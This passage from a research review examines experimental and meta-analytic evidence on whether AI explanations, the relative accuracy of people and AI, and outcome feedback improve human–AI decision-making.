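This evidence supports a claim about the explanation effect less directly than it appears to. The table records synergy, so an explanation can improve on unexplained advice and still count as a failure. In the food-image experiment, for instance, people did better with explanations than without them, but the result still counts as a failure. In two of the five successes, the explanations were also interactive, and the benefit may have come from the interaction.

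Fok and Weld also already knew the results when they judged which explanations allow verification. Haag's argument about the fit between format and task has the same weakness. But Fok and Weld do state some predictions in advance. Suppose people have to say which of three exits has the shortest path from the entrance. Fok and Weld predict that people will not outperform the AI if they see only the shortest path to its chosen exit, but will if they see the shortest paths to all three.

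Fok and Weld acknowledge that an explanation can also raise accuracy just by persuading people to follow an accurate AI, without helping them verify its advice. For the same reason, they object to treating every acceptance of wrong advice as a mistake. A person who is right 60% of the time and unsure of a case acts sensibly by following an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even if the AI turns out to be wrong in that case.

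They also accept that verification is a matter of degree. An explanation that draws 90% of the path through a maze would still save a person most of the work. If the path crosses a wall, the explanation is bad, but the maze may still have a solution. No explanation can let anyone verify a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, because part of what decides the outcome has not happened yet.

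### Factory workers and radiologists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest gains. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 employees inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. In an online experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one. All participants saw an AI score from 0 to 100, where anything below 90 meant a suspected problem. About half also saw a heatmap of the image regions that influenced the score.

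Balanced accuracy, which gives problem images and normal images equal weight, rose by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). In the factory, the median error rate fell by four-fifths and the mean fell by about two-thirds, from 11.4% to 3.7%. Neither group took longer with the heatmaps.

The published test statistics correspond to standardized mean differences (SMDs) of about 1.0 for the factory workers and 0.5 for the radiologists. The radiologists' gain is at the upper end of the rough prediction interval from Haag's data (−0.4 to 0.5), and the factory workers' gain is far above it.

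Senoner and colleagues report how often people followed correct predictions and overruled wrong ones. The AI's published detection rates imply that it was right on 195 of the 200 circuit boards and 45 of the 50 X-rays, so the formula can be used to calculate ordinary accuracy:

| | Correct advice followed, % | Wrong advice followed, % | Balanced accuracy, % | Ordinary accuracy, % (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
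| Factory, score only | 93.5 | 13.6 | 88.6 | 93.3 |
| Factory, score and heatmap | 98.6 | 3.1 | 96.3 | 98.6 |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4 | 42.3 | 79.1 | 70.9 |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 82.1 | 49.2 | 83.8 | 79.0 |

In the factory, the heatmaps helped people both follow correct advice and reject wrong advice more often, as Fok and Weld would expect of an explanation that people can check. But following more correct advice accounted for 5.0 points of the 5.2-point gain in ordinary accuracy, and rejecting more wrong advice for less than 0.3, because the AI was wrong on only five images.

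The radiologists' results look more like those on the beer reviews. With heatmaps, they followed more correct advice and also more wrong advice. Their ordinary accuracy still rose by 8 points because the AI was right 90% of the time. They gained 8.7 points from cases where it was right and lost 0.7 from cases where it was wrong. The increase in overreliance is uncertain because it comes from five images and the researchers report no significance test for it.

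The radiologists were more accurate with heatmaps because they raised fewer false alarms. They found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions whether or not they had a heatmap. But they reported a lesion in about a third of the clear X-rays without a heatmap, and in slightly under a quarter with one. In practice, that would spare some healthy patients an unnecessary scan.

Both baselines may have been unusually weak. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was, and a score of 85 out of 100 is easy to misread when it signals a problem. Radiologists without heatmaps rejected more than a quarter of the AI's correct predictions. Telling them that the AI was right on nine out of ten X-rays might have provided some of the benefit of heatmaps.

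Senoner and colleagues point out that they studied only visual inspection with heatmaps, and that defects and lesions were more common in the experiments than in practice. They also excluded eight factory workers who ran out of time or approved every product. The sample was small enough that these exclusions could matter, but the results held with those workers included.

### Doubtful reasons in radiology reports

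In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) present evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance even among laypeople. They report a 2019 experiment in which 4,302 people on Mechanical Turk each read a sentence from a radiology report and said whether it described something normal or abnormal. Some saw no advice, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a line naming the words it was based on. At least three people in each condition judged every sentence, and the researchers scored the majority answer.

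Overall, explanations multiplied the odds of a correct majority answer by about 1.5. The benefit was clearest on sentences that people without advice had misjudged:

| Sentences that people without advice misjudged | Unexplained advice, % correct | Explained advice, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76.4 | 88.9 |
| AI wrong | 25 | 50 |

When the AI was wrong, the majority followed it on 75% of these sentences without an explanation and on 50% with one. The researchers noticed that some explanations of wrong predictions named words with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as "left" or "canal". A reader who sees that the AI called a finding abnormal because of the word "left" has good reason to doubt it. Fok and Weld consider such revealing mistakes rare, but they may be common in a simple model like this one, which was trained on at most 727 sentences and, in one version, on only a fifth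 of them.

The result comes from an experiment with only 184 majority answers on misjudged sentences, and the AI was wrong in a minority of those. Majority voting also enlarges differences in individual answers. If three equally able people answer independently, a rise from about 33% to 50% in their individual answers becomes a rise from 25% to 50% in their majority answers.

In Genc and colleagues' regression results, explanations had a significant benefit when the AI's confidence was low and almost none when it was high. This fits the idea that explanations help most where there are mistakes to catch. However, the paper's abstract states that explanations worked better when the AI was confident.

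### What the helpful cases have in common

The workers' expertise does not seem to explain why the factory experiment succeeded. Senoner and colleagues repeated it with laypeople on Mechanical Turk, whose balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points with heatmaps, nearly as much as the factory workers'. It is therefore hard to attribute the disappointing results in other experiments simply to their use of laypeople.

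It is more plausible that explanations help when people can check the AI's answer by looking where the explanation points. A worker who looks at the highlighted spot in an image can usually see whether a component is missing. People judging a film or beer review have to weigh the whole text, and people judging a defendant cannot see the answer anywhere. This matches Fok and Weld's argument, although they class heatmaps in general as explanations that do not allow verification. The CV experiment with bars fits this account less well. The answer was in the CV, and the bars showed people which criteria to check, yet the gain was small and not significant. Perhaps checking several criteria in two pages of text was still too much work.

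How much good advice people reject also matters. The radiologists ignored 28% of the AI's correct predictions, so an explanation that made them trust the AI more could help a great deal. The beer-review participants ignored at most 13%. Before building explanations, an organisation can check how often its staff overrule the AI when it is right.

Finally, an explanation can expose a mistake only if the reason it gives looks wrong. The simple model in the radiology-report experiment sometimes gave absurd reasons. A more capable AI may make fewer mistakes but give more convincing reasons for them, making them harder to catch. In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, the gain also seemed to come from cases where the AI's advice was wrong, though on only three loans.

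*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found both positive and negative effects of explanations and displays of uncertainty.

These differences were identified after the results were known, and no experiment here varied them one at a time. A direct test would add a third group to the factory experiment and show it heatmaps that look just as convincing but highlight irrelevant parts of the circuit board. If that group also followed more of the AI's correct advice, the original heatmaps would be working largely by persuasion. If the gain disappeared, people would have to be using the original heatmaps to check the advice.

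## Does it matter whether the AI is more accurate than the person?

How well a person and an AI do together depends heavily on which is more accurate. People with AI advice outperform, on average, both the AI alone and people alone when people are the more accurate. When the AI is more accurate, people gain even more from its advice but still do worse than the AI alone. It is unknown whether relative accuracy also changes what an explanation adds, because few experiments have varied both.

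### People with advice against the better of the two

The main evidence comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found 5,126 papers and kept 74, which report 106 experiments. These experiments yielded 370 effect sizes because many tested several versions of a system. Each experiment had to report the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the person with the AI, because synergy cannot be calculated without all three. It did not need to include a group that received AI advice without explanations.

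| | Effects | Synergy (95% CI) | Augmentation (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |

On average, people performed better with AI advice than without it, but leaving each task to whichever of the two was better would have improved performance more. The synergy estimate, which compares people using AI with the better of the two alone, stays between −0.28 and −0.19 when the researchers leave out any single paper, experiment or effect. The augmentation estimate, which compares people using AI with unaided people, is probably somewhat too high, because small experiments reported larger gains than large ones did, which can be a sign of selective publication.

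Effects vary widely around the average loss. With the published τ² of 1.19, a rough prediction interval for synergy runs from −2.4 to 1.9. Of the 315 effects from decision tasks scored on accuracy, 140 (44%) were positive, meaning that people with AI advice outperformed both the unaided person and the AI alone.

When the person alone is more accurate than the AI, synergy and augmentation are the same comparison, because both use the unaided person as the baseline. The two figures in the last row differ only because they come from models fitted to all 370 effects. When the researchers analyzed just the 121 effects in this group, both figures were 0.39, and that is the safer estimate.

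When the AI alone is more accurate than the person alone, people improve by 0.74 with its help but remain 0.54 behind it. If both figures are on roughly the same scale, AI assistance closes a little over half of the gap. A hospital that must leave diagnoses to its doctors should therefore still want the more accurate AI, even though synergy is negative in this case.

The split is between different experiments, and the AI's lead may coincide with other features of the task. For example, synergy was −1.08 for tasks based on numerical data and 0.07 for tasks based on images. The researchers tested such features one at a time, so their results don't show how much of the split would remain if the tasks were alike.

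Using the higher of the unaided people's and the AI's scores as the baseline also lowers the synergy estimate slightly. Suppose unaided people, the AI and people with advice all have a true accuracy of 75%, so true synergy is zero. If an experiment has 25 unaided people whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of their average is 2 points. The baseline is their average when that is above 75% and the AI's 75% otherwise, so it is 75.8% on average. The experiment will therefore tend to show a synergy of −0.8 points, or −0.08 standard deviations.

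If every experiment had a bias this large, it would account for about a third of the −0.23. It probably accounts for less, because the bias almost disappears when the person and the AI are 5 points apart. The bias also cannot explain the positive synergy where people are better, because an unaided group that scores well by luck makes the person look better than the AI and also makes the baseline too high. Synergy in that row is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

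### Birds, hotel reviews and satellite images

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with an experiment that held the AI's accuracy constant across tasks. Cabrera et al. (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each 30 cases from one of three tasks. A scripted AI was right on 22 of the 30, or 73%.

| Task | Unaided person | AI acting alone | Person with AI |
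|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Classifying satellite images | about 90% | 73% | no significant change |

People were worse than the AI at spotting fake reviews, and even with its help they were less accurate than the AI alone. When identifying birds, people were better than the AI, and with its help they were more accurate than either was alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. But the AI's help improved people's accuracy more on reviews (14 points) than on birds (9 points).

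The details of the experiment only partly support this explanation. Some participants saw the AI's answers alone. Others also saw warnings about the kinds of cases it handled badly, such as a note that it was right only 20% of the time on that type of image. The figures of 69% and 90% appear to come from participants who saw the warnings. The confidence intervals Cabrera et al. give for that group's gains over unaided people are centered on 14 and 8 points. The AI's answers alone did not significantly raise overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

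The warnings mattered for images of two similar woodpecker species, which the AI identified correctly only one time in five. On these images, people who saw the AI's answers without warnings did significantly worse than unaided people, while people who saw warnings did not. So people who were more accurate than the AI overall still accepted bad advice they could have rejected. The researchers had also told everyone that the AI was 90% accurate, which may have made people trust it too much.

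On the satellite images, where people were better still, they caught the AI's mistakes without being warned. They also did better on the images that the AI usually got right, but not by enough to raise their overall score significantly. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain.

### What it takes to outperform the AI

When people go against the AI's advice, they may correct a mistake, turn a right answer into a wrong one, or replace one wrong answer with another. Only the first two change the score:

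accuracy with advice − AI's accuracy = share of cases corrected − share of cases spoiled

To outperform the AI, people must therefore correct more of its wrong answers than they spoil of its right ones. In the bird task, people got 90% of the 30 cases right. That is 27 right answers to the AI's 22, so on average they corrected five more answers than they spoiled. In the review task, people averaged 20.7 right answers to the AI's 22, so they spoiled 1.3 more than they corrected.

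For tasks with two options, the condition can be written with the follow rates from the accuracy formula, where p is the AI's accuracy and people follow right advice at rate c and wrong advice at rate w:

(1 − w) ÷ (1 − c) > p ÷ (1 − p)

The left side is how many times as often people reject wrong advice as right advice. The right side is the odds that the AI is right. An AI that is right 75% of the time has odds of 3, so people must reject wrong advice more than three times as often as right advice. At 90% the ratio must exceed 9, and at 95% it must exceed 19.

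The experiments with heatmaps by Senoner and colleagues show how demanding this is. The ratios below come from their published follow rates.

| | AI right | Ratio needed | Ratio with score only | Ratio with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 97.5% | 39 | 13 | 69 |
| Radiologists | 90% | 9 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Heatmaps raised the factory workers' accuracy from below the AI's to slightly above it, although the AI was wrong on only five images. The radiologists also improved with heatmaps, by 8 points, but remained far less accurate than the AI.

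People who get advice from an AI sometimes introduce about as many errors as they correct, which leaves them about as accurate as the AI. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), the AI was right on 66.7% of cases. Participants averaged between 65.5% and 66.9% in the three conditions, which included advice with and without explanations. They rejected some wrong recommendations but also failed to adopt almost a fifth of the right ones.

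When a question has more than two possible answers, the condition is even harder to meet, because people who reject a wrong answer must still find the right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, and one group saw the AI's two most likely answers. People in that group adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time.

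People who are less accurate than the AI tend to fail the condition because they know little that the AI doesn't and can lose more accuracy by relying on their own judgment instead of the AI's. In a hypothetical task with two options, the AI is right 75% of the time. One person knows the answer in 10% of cases, guesses in the rest, and scores 55% without the AI. Another knows the answer in 60% of cases, guesses in the rest, and scores 80%.

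Suppose both people keep the answers they know and follow the AI in all other cases. The weaker person then scores 77.5%, only 2.5 points above the AI, and would lose that lead by guessing in one in nine unfamiliar cases. The stronger person scores 90%, 10 points above their unaided score, and would lose that gain only by guessing in every unfamiliar case.

The example assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the AI is equally accurate on familiar and unfamiliar cases. But people are sometimes confident and wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. Someone who is close to guessing has little basis for telling right advice from wrong, however willing they are to overrule the AI.

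Negative synergy can therefore mean that people used the advice badly or that they had little to add to it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates these by comparing people's results with a benchmark, the best score achievable by combining their own predictions with the AI's advice. In the invented example, the benchmark is 77.5% for the weaker person and 90% for the stronger one. If the weaker person scored 70%, most of the shortfall from the benchmark would be avoidable, but even perfect use of the advice would barely beat the AI. The pooled figure of −0.54 combines both problems.

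In *Nature Human Behaviour*'s *Peer Review Information*, one referee objected to judging these systems by average performance, arguing that either the person or the AI usually dominates on average and that organisations keep people involved mainly to catch rare but serious errors. The same objection applies to the condition above, because it counts every error equally. In the published article, Vaccaro and colleagues accept the point and recommend measures that account for how serious different errors are.

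### Explanations made no detectable difference

Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant difference in synergy or augmentation between systems that included an explanation and those that didn't. The estimates are in the supplement to their 2024 preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*

| | Effects | Synergy (95% CI) | Augmentation (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an explanation | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
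| Without an explanation | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |

The supplement's p-values for synergy, 0.212 with explanations and 0.008 without, do not match the intervals. Both intervals exclude zero, and they imply p-values of about 0.01 with explanations and 0.04 without. The printed values, which could mislead a reader into thinking that explanations remove the loss, seem to come from other rows of the table.

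In an experiment that has all the necessary groups, the explanation effect equals augmentation with explanations minus augmentation without them, because both are measured against the same unaided group. In the pooled figures, this difference is −0.03. This estimate is less reliable than those of Schemmer and Haag because the two rows may come from different experiments.

It is also imprecise. If we treat the two rows as independent, the difference has a rough interval from −0.20 to 0.14, and the same calculation for synergy gives −0.31 to 0.23. Haag's average of 0.09 lies inside both. The result is therefore compatible with no effect of explanations, a small benefit or a small harm, and it does not contradict the pooled estimates from experiments that directly compared explained and unexplained advice.

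### Should researchers study explanations less?

Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers "may wish to de-emphasize" work on explanations, confidence scores and types of participant. They recommend more work on the relative accuracy of people and AI, the type of task and the division of labour.

Dividing the task between the person and the AI is worth studying. The two had separate parts of the task, decided in advance, in only three of the 106 experiments. The supplement describes one by Hemmer and colleagues (2023), in which an AI classified an image if its confidence in its own answer was higher than its confidence in the person's, and otherwise passed the image to the person. The combination was right on 84% of images, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. This is synergy even though people were less accurate than the AI, and the person never had to decide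 whether to trust the AI's advice.

But the statistical evidence is no stronger for dividing the labour than for explanations. Synergy with a planned division of labour was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, and did not differ significantly from synergy in other experiments. The researchers report the division of labour as a non-significant moderator in their results but call it significant in their discussion. If a non-significant result is a reason to study explanations less, it is also a reason to study the division of labour less. A better reason to favour studying the division of labour is that researchers have hardly tested it, while they have tested explanations many times and found small average effects.

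The analysis also treats all explanations as one category. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), feature attribution made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Example-based explanations helped people when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong, and people who saw them outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone. This is only one experiment, so examples may not work better in general, but averaging the two formats would have hidden the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other features, such as the type of AI, but say they had too few studies to test this. A later reanalysis examines one such feature, whether people receive feedback.

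Designers can adjust explanations to increase synergy, but they should not adjust relative accuracy for that purpose, because choosing a less accurate AI can increase synergy and still lead to more wrong decisions. In the invented example, the stronger person could score at most 90% with an AI that is right 75% of the time, a synergy of 10 points. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same person could reach 96%, but synergy would be only 6 points.

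The advice is reasonable if it means running fewer experiments that add an arbitrary explanation and report whether average accuracy changed. But the pooled results don't settle when explanations help, so the advice is too broad if it discourages experiments on that question.

### Does the AI's lead change the explanation effect?

The split by relative accuracy concerns synergy, so explanations could still add the same amount whether the AI is better or worse than the person. Haag could not test this. He had to leave out some possible influences, including the AI's accuracy, because most studies did not report the necessary measures or the values were too similar.

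Some experimenters deliberately make the AI about as accurate as the people using it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) aimed for a simulated AI about as accurate as people, who had scored 83.5% in pilot studies, so that participants would have no extra incentive to rely on it too much or too little. Bansal and colleagues also matched the AI's accuracy to people's. Matching makes a single experiment easier to interpret but leaves little variation in the accuracy gap to analyze across experiments.

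Alufaisan and colleagues came closer to testing this. In their experiments on income and reoffending, the AI's accuracy varied randomly between participants, and only some of them saw explanations. The AI's accuracy accounted for 28% of the variation in participants' accuracy, while explanations made no significant difference. But they do not report whether explanations helped more when the AI was more accurate. With only 200 people receiving advice, they could have detected such a difference only if it was large.

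A few experiments covered earlier provide enough figures for a rough comparison:

| Task | Unaided, % correct | AI acting alone, % correct | AI's lead, points | Explanation effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fat in food | 46.5 | 75 | 28.5 | +6.0 |
| Income | 64.0 | 84 | 20 | +3.0 |
| Reoffending | 63.7 | 69 | 5 | −3.9 |
| Job applicants, heatmap with time limit | 70.6 | 75 | 4 | +0.7 |
| Beer reviews, highlighting against confidence score | 82 | 84 | 2 | −1.0 to −1.5 |

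The two largest gains from explanations occurred where the AI had the largest lead over the person. This would fit if explanations mainly make people follow the AI more often, since doing so improves accuracy more when the AI is much better than the person. But these are only five comparisons, selected because the figures were available, and they differ in task and explanation format. Most of the effects are also small enough to be due to chance.

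*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a newer experiment, does not fit the pattern. Participants learned that the AI had historically been right about 76% of the time. After they saw its answer, their accuracy rose to 49.8%, still about 26 points below the AI's. An explanation could have helped a great deal just by persuading them to follow the AI more often. After they saw one, their accuracy was 48.8%, although their confidence had increased. Because the same participants saw the explanation after they had already made a decision using the AI's answer, some may have been reluctant to change it.

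A direct test would use one task and two AI systems, one less accurate than unaided people and one more accurate, with a separate group of people using each system with and without explanations. It would need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or more than 3,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the effects of explanations for the two systems. An easier first step would be for experimenters always to report how accurate the AI and unaided people were on the cases they used. A later meta-analysis could then compare the effect of explanations across studies with different gaps between AI and human accuracy.

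## Do explanations help more when people learn whether they were right?

Explanations may help more when people find out after each decision whether they were right, but the evidence for this is weak. A reanalysis of the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis found the highest synergy when people received both explanations and *outcome feedback*, in which researchers told them the correct answer. But that result comes from only four articles, and two experiments that randomized both explanations and feedback found no sign that feedback makes explanations more useful.

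### How feedback could make an explanation useful

People who never learn the correct answers can judge an explanation only by how sensible it seems. With feedback, they can also learn which explanations tend to come with reliable advice. For example, a radiologist might notice after several dozen X-rays that the AI is usually right when it highlights part of the lung and often wrong when it highlights the edge of the image. The radiologist can then use the highlighting to decide when to overrule the AI, without knowing how the AI works.

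In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) propose that explanations and confidence scores are extra clues that people can learn to interpret. They also suggest that an explanation can draw attention to the features of a case that matter, which would make people better at the task itself.

Both kinds of learning take practice. Someone who judges 30 cases with an AI that is right 80% of the time will see only about six mistakes, which gives them little chance to learn what kind of explanation comes with a mistake.

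### What the reanalysis found

Berger and colleagues re-examined all 370 effect sizes in the original meta-analysis and recorded whether each experimental condition gave people a chance to learn. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback in any condition, and they account for 98 of the effects. Three of those ten examined how people's use of the AI changed over the session, and the other seven reported only averages.

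The team then used *robust Bayesian meta-regression* to test whether synergy was higher with feedback. A meta-regression estimates how effect sizes vary with a feature of the studies, here the presence of feedback. The "robust" version fits many models. Some assume that feedback matters and others that it doesn't, and some allow for selective publication. It then averages their estimates, giving more weight to the models that account better for the data.

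A *Bayes factor* measures how strongly the data favour one group of models over another. If the Bayes factor for feedback is 3, the data are three times as probable under the models in which feedback matters as under those in which it doesn't. If it is 1, the data favour neither group. Berger and colleagues gave the two groups equal probability at the start, so a Bayes factor of 3 would mean a 75% probability that feedback matters.

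The table shows the estimated synergy with 95% credible intervals. Each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the models and their starting assumptions are right.

| | No feedback | Feedback | Bayes factor for feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All effects | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00), 272 effects | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34), 98 effects | 2.36 |
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11), 148 effects | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48), 24 effects | 21 |
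| Without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10), 124 effects | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28), 74 effects | 0.59 |

Across all effects, the evidence that feedback matters is slight, with a probability of 70% (Bayes factor 2.36). The probability is 95% among effects with explanations and 37% among those without. With explanations, synergy is 0.60 higher when people get feedback than when they don't (0 to 0.94). Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations increase synergy mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

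The published article reports the same main estimates as the preprint but makes a more cautious claim. The preprint's title was *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, while the published title describes learning as "understudied but promising".

Some of the effect counts are inconsistent. Berger and colleagues say they took the coding of explanations from Vaccaro and colleagues' data, but the two cells with explanations contain 172 effects, while Vaccaro and colleagues counted 142. In the latest preprint's supplement, the numbers of effects listed for the ten feedback studies add up to 68, not 98. Both gaps are 30, so they may have the same cause. Only rerunning the models would show how the estimates would change.

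### Does the combination matter, or only the feedback?

The difference of 0.60 is between explained advice with feedback and explained advice without it, so it measures what feedback adds when advice is explained. The two cells in the feedback column show what explanations add when people get feedback. Synergy is 0.32 higher with explanations, with a rough interval from −0.16 to 0.80 if the cells are treated as independent. Without feedback, synergy is 0.17 lower with explanations (−0.47 to 0.14). Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero.

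The claim that explanations work mainly with feedback depends on the gap between those two differences, which is about 0.5, with a rough interval from −0.1 to 1.1. Berger and colleagues fitted separate models for effects with and without explanations. Finding strong evidence in one model and none in the other does not directly test whether the effects differ.

The pattern could also come from other differences between the studies, since none of the 74 varied feedback experimentally. To check for this, the team added each of the features that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined to the model, one at a time. The effects kept the same direction in all 12 models. This is somewhat reassuring, but an effect can keep its direction while becoming much smaller or less certain, and testing one feature at a time can miss the influence of several combined.

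### Four articles behind the positive estimate

According to the supplement, only four of the ten feedback studies included explanations. Bansal and colleagues used reviews and law school questions; Alufaisan and colleagues used predictions of income and reoffending; He, Kuiper and Gadiraju used image labelling; and Yang and colleagues used images of leaves and livers. All 24 effects in the most important cell, which combines explanations with feedback, therefore come from these four articles.

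Bansal's and Alufaisan's teams also included groups who got feedback but no explanation, so they could directly test what explanations add when people learn the correct answers. Neither team found that explanations significantly improved accuracy.

In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, participants learned after every case whether they were right. On beer reviews, they were more accurate than the AI by 5 percentage points when they saw only its answer and confidence score, and by 4 points when they also saw the words that had influenced that answer, so the explanations did not cause the gain.

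Other features of these experiments besides feedback also favoured synergy. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, which left each with more of the other's mistakes to correct. The robustness check by Berger's team may not account for this, because the original meta-analysis recorded only whether the person or the AI was better, not by how much. Bansal and colleagues also paid participants in the review tasks an extra $0.50 for scoring above 90% and $1.00 for scoring above 95%. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, so nobody could earn a bonus just by following it.

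Alufaisan and colleagues also gave feedback after every decision, and let people practise on 10 cases before the 50 that counted. But the AI was much more accurate than the participants, and everyone received $4 whatever their score. People with explained advice scored 11 points below the AI when predicting income and 9 points below it when predicting reoffending. Ten of the 100 people with unexplained advice did better than the AI, compared with 4 of the 100 with explained advice. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from what the proposed mechanism predicts.

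The positive average for explanations with feedback must therefore come from the other three articles. Sorting the 68 estimates in Haag's meta-analysis by whether participants got feedback would be a more direct check. Those estimates measure the effect of the explanations themselves, so they would not show a false benefit just because an AI was about as accurate as its users.

Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary the opportunity to learn. They also think they may have underestimated the benefit, because an average over a whole session includes the early cases, before anyone has learned much. In three studies with data on individual cases, they found that people came to follow the more accurate AI only if they had informative signals to learn from.

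### Experiments that varied both

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021; final version 2024) randomized both feedback and explanations in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*. In two experiments with 1,511 people in total, participants estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They first judged 12 couples without help, then saw an AI's prediction for each couple and could revise their answer. The first two couples were for practice.

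The researchers assigned people to one of six groups. A third saw no explanation, a third saw a chart of the factors that mattered most to the AI overall, and a third saw a chart of the factors behind each prediction. Half of each third also learned after each revised answer whether the couple had matched.

The estimates below are the midpoints of the published 95% intervals for the error in people's final predictions, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean greater accuracy.

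| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | −0.16 (−0.27 to −0.06) | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.06) |
| Explanation of the AI overall | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.04) | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.12) |
| Explanation of each prediction | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |

Feedback made people significantly more accurate in the first experiment but not in the second. Neither explanation had a significant effect in either experiment, and feedback did not significantly change their effects. Each group had about 120 to 130 people, roughly enough for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.5 standard deviations, the size of the gap in the reanalysis. A smaller interaction could easily have gone undetected.

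However, the task gave people little chance to learn. They received feedback on a dozen couples, and the AI was right about 79% of the time in tests on new data, so most people would have seen only two or three mistakes. Whether two people want to meet again also depends on many things missing from the researchers' data. Berger and colleagues warn that feedback helps little when outcomes are noisy or the available information does not predict them well. These experiments are therefore better evidence about short studies with hard-to-predict outcomes than about working with the same AI for months.

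Feedback changed how people used the AI's advice more than it changed their accuracy. Ahn and colleagues measured how far each person moved from their first estimate toward the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who moves from 40% to 50% when the AI predicts 60% scores 0.5. Feedback raised this score by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It also made extreme reactions more common. People moved past the AI's prediction in 21% of cases with feedback and 8% without it, and moved away from it in 7% of cases with feedback and 3% without it. After following advice that turned out to be worse than their own first estimate, people with feedback relied less on the AI for the next couple of cases.

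The researchers believe these extreme reactions explain why greater trust did not lead to a matching gain in accuracy. This is plausible for people who moved away from the advice, but less so for those who moved past it. In the researchers' regression, accuracy improved most when people moved about twice as far as the AI suggested.

The scoring may explain this odd result. The researchers measured how far each estimate was from 100% if the couple matched, or from 0% if they didn't, and averaged these errors. If a couple has a 70% chance of matching, an estimate of 70% gives an average error of 42 points, while an estimate of 100% gives 30. This measure favors exaggerated estimates, although the formula for participants' pay did not. The researchers had not originally planned to use this measure, but they report similar results with others.

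### Newer evidence on feedback and learning

In *Tell me more, tell me more*, Förster, Broder and colleagues tested whether explanations help people learn from feedback. They had 573 people match Google Street View pictures to cities and receive feedback from an AI. People learned more when the feedback came with explanations. This supports part of the mechanism that Berger's team proposes, since better knowledge of the task could also help people recognise bad advice. But people who get better at recognising cities may not get better at judging when to overrule an AI.

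*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports two experiments that were identical except that only the first gave people feedback after each conversation with an AI assistant. With feedback, people's reliance on more and less helpful assistants diverged as they gained experience. Without it, their reliance did not change systematically over the session. This supports the idea that people need feedback, and not only repeated exposure, to learn how far to trust an AI. However, the experiments compared more and less helpful assistants and did not isolate the effect of explanations.

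Even if feedback makes explanations more useful, many workplaces cannot provide it after every decision. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) gave participants no feedback because professionals often receive it very late or not at all. A doctor who sends a patient home, for example, may never hear whether the diagnosis was right. Employers could provide feedback during training by having staff practise with the AI on old cases whose outcomes are known. That would help only if people kept using what they had learned after the feedback stopped. Researchers could test this by withdrawing feedback halfway through an experiment.

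## Does the result hold for generative AI?

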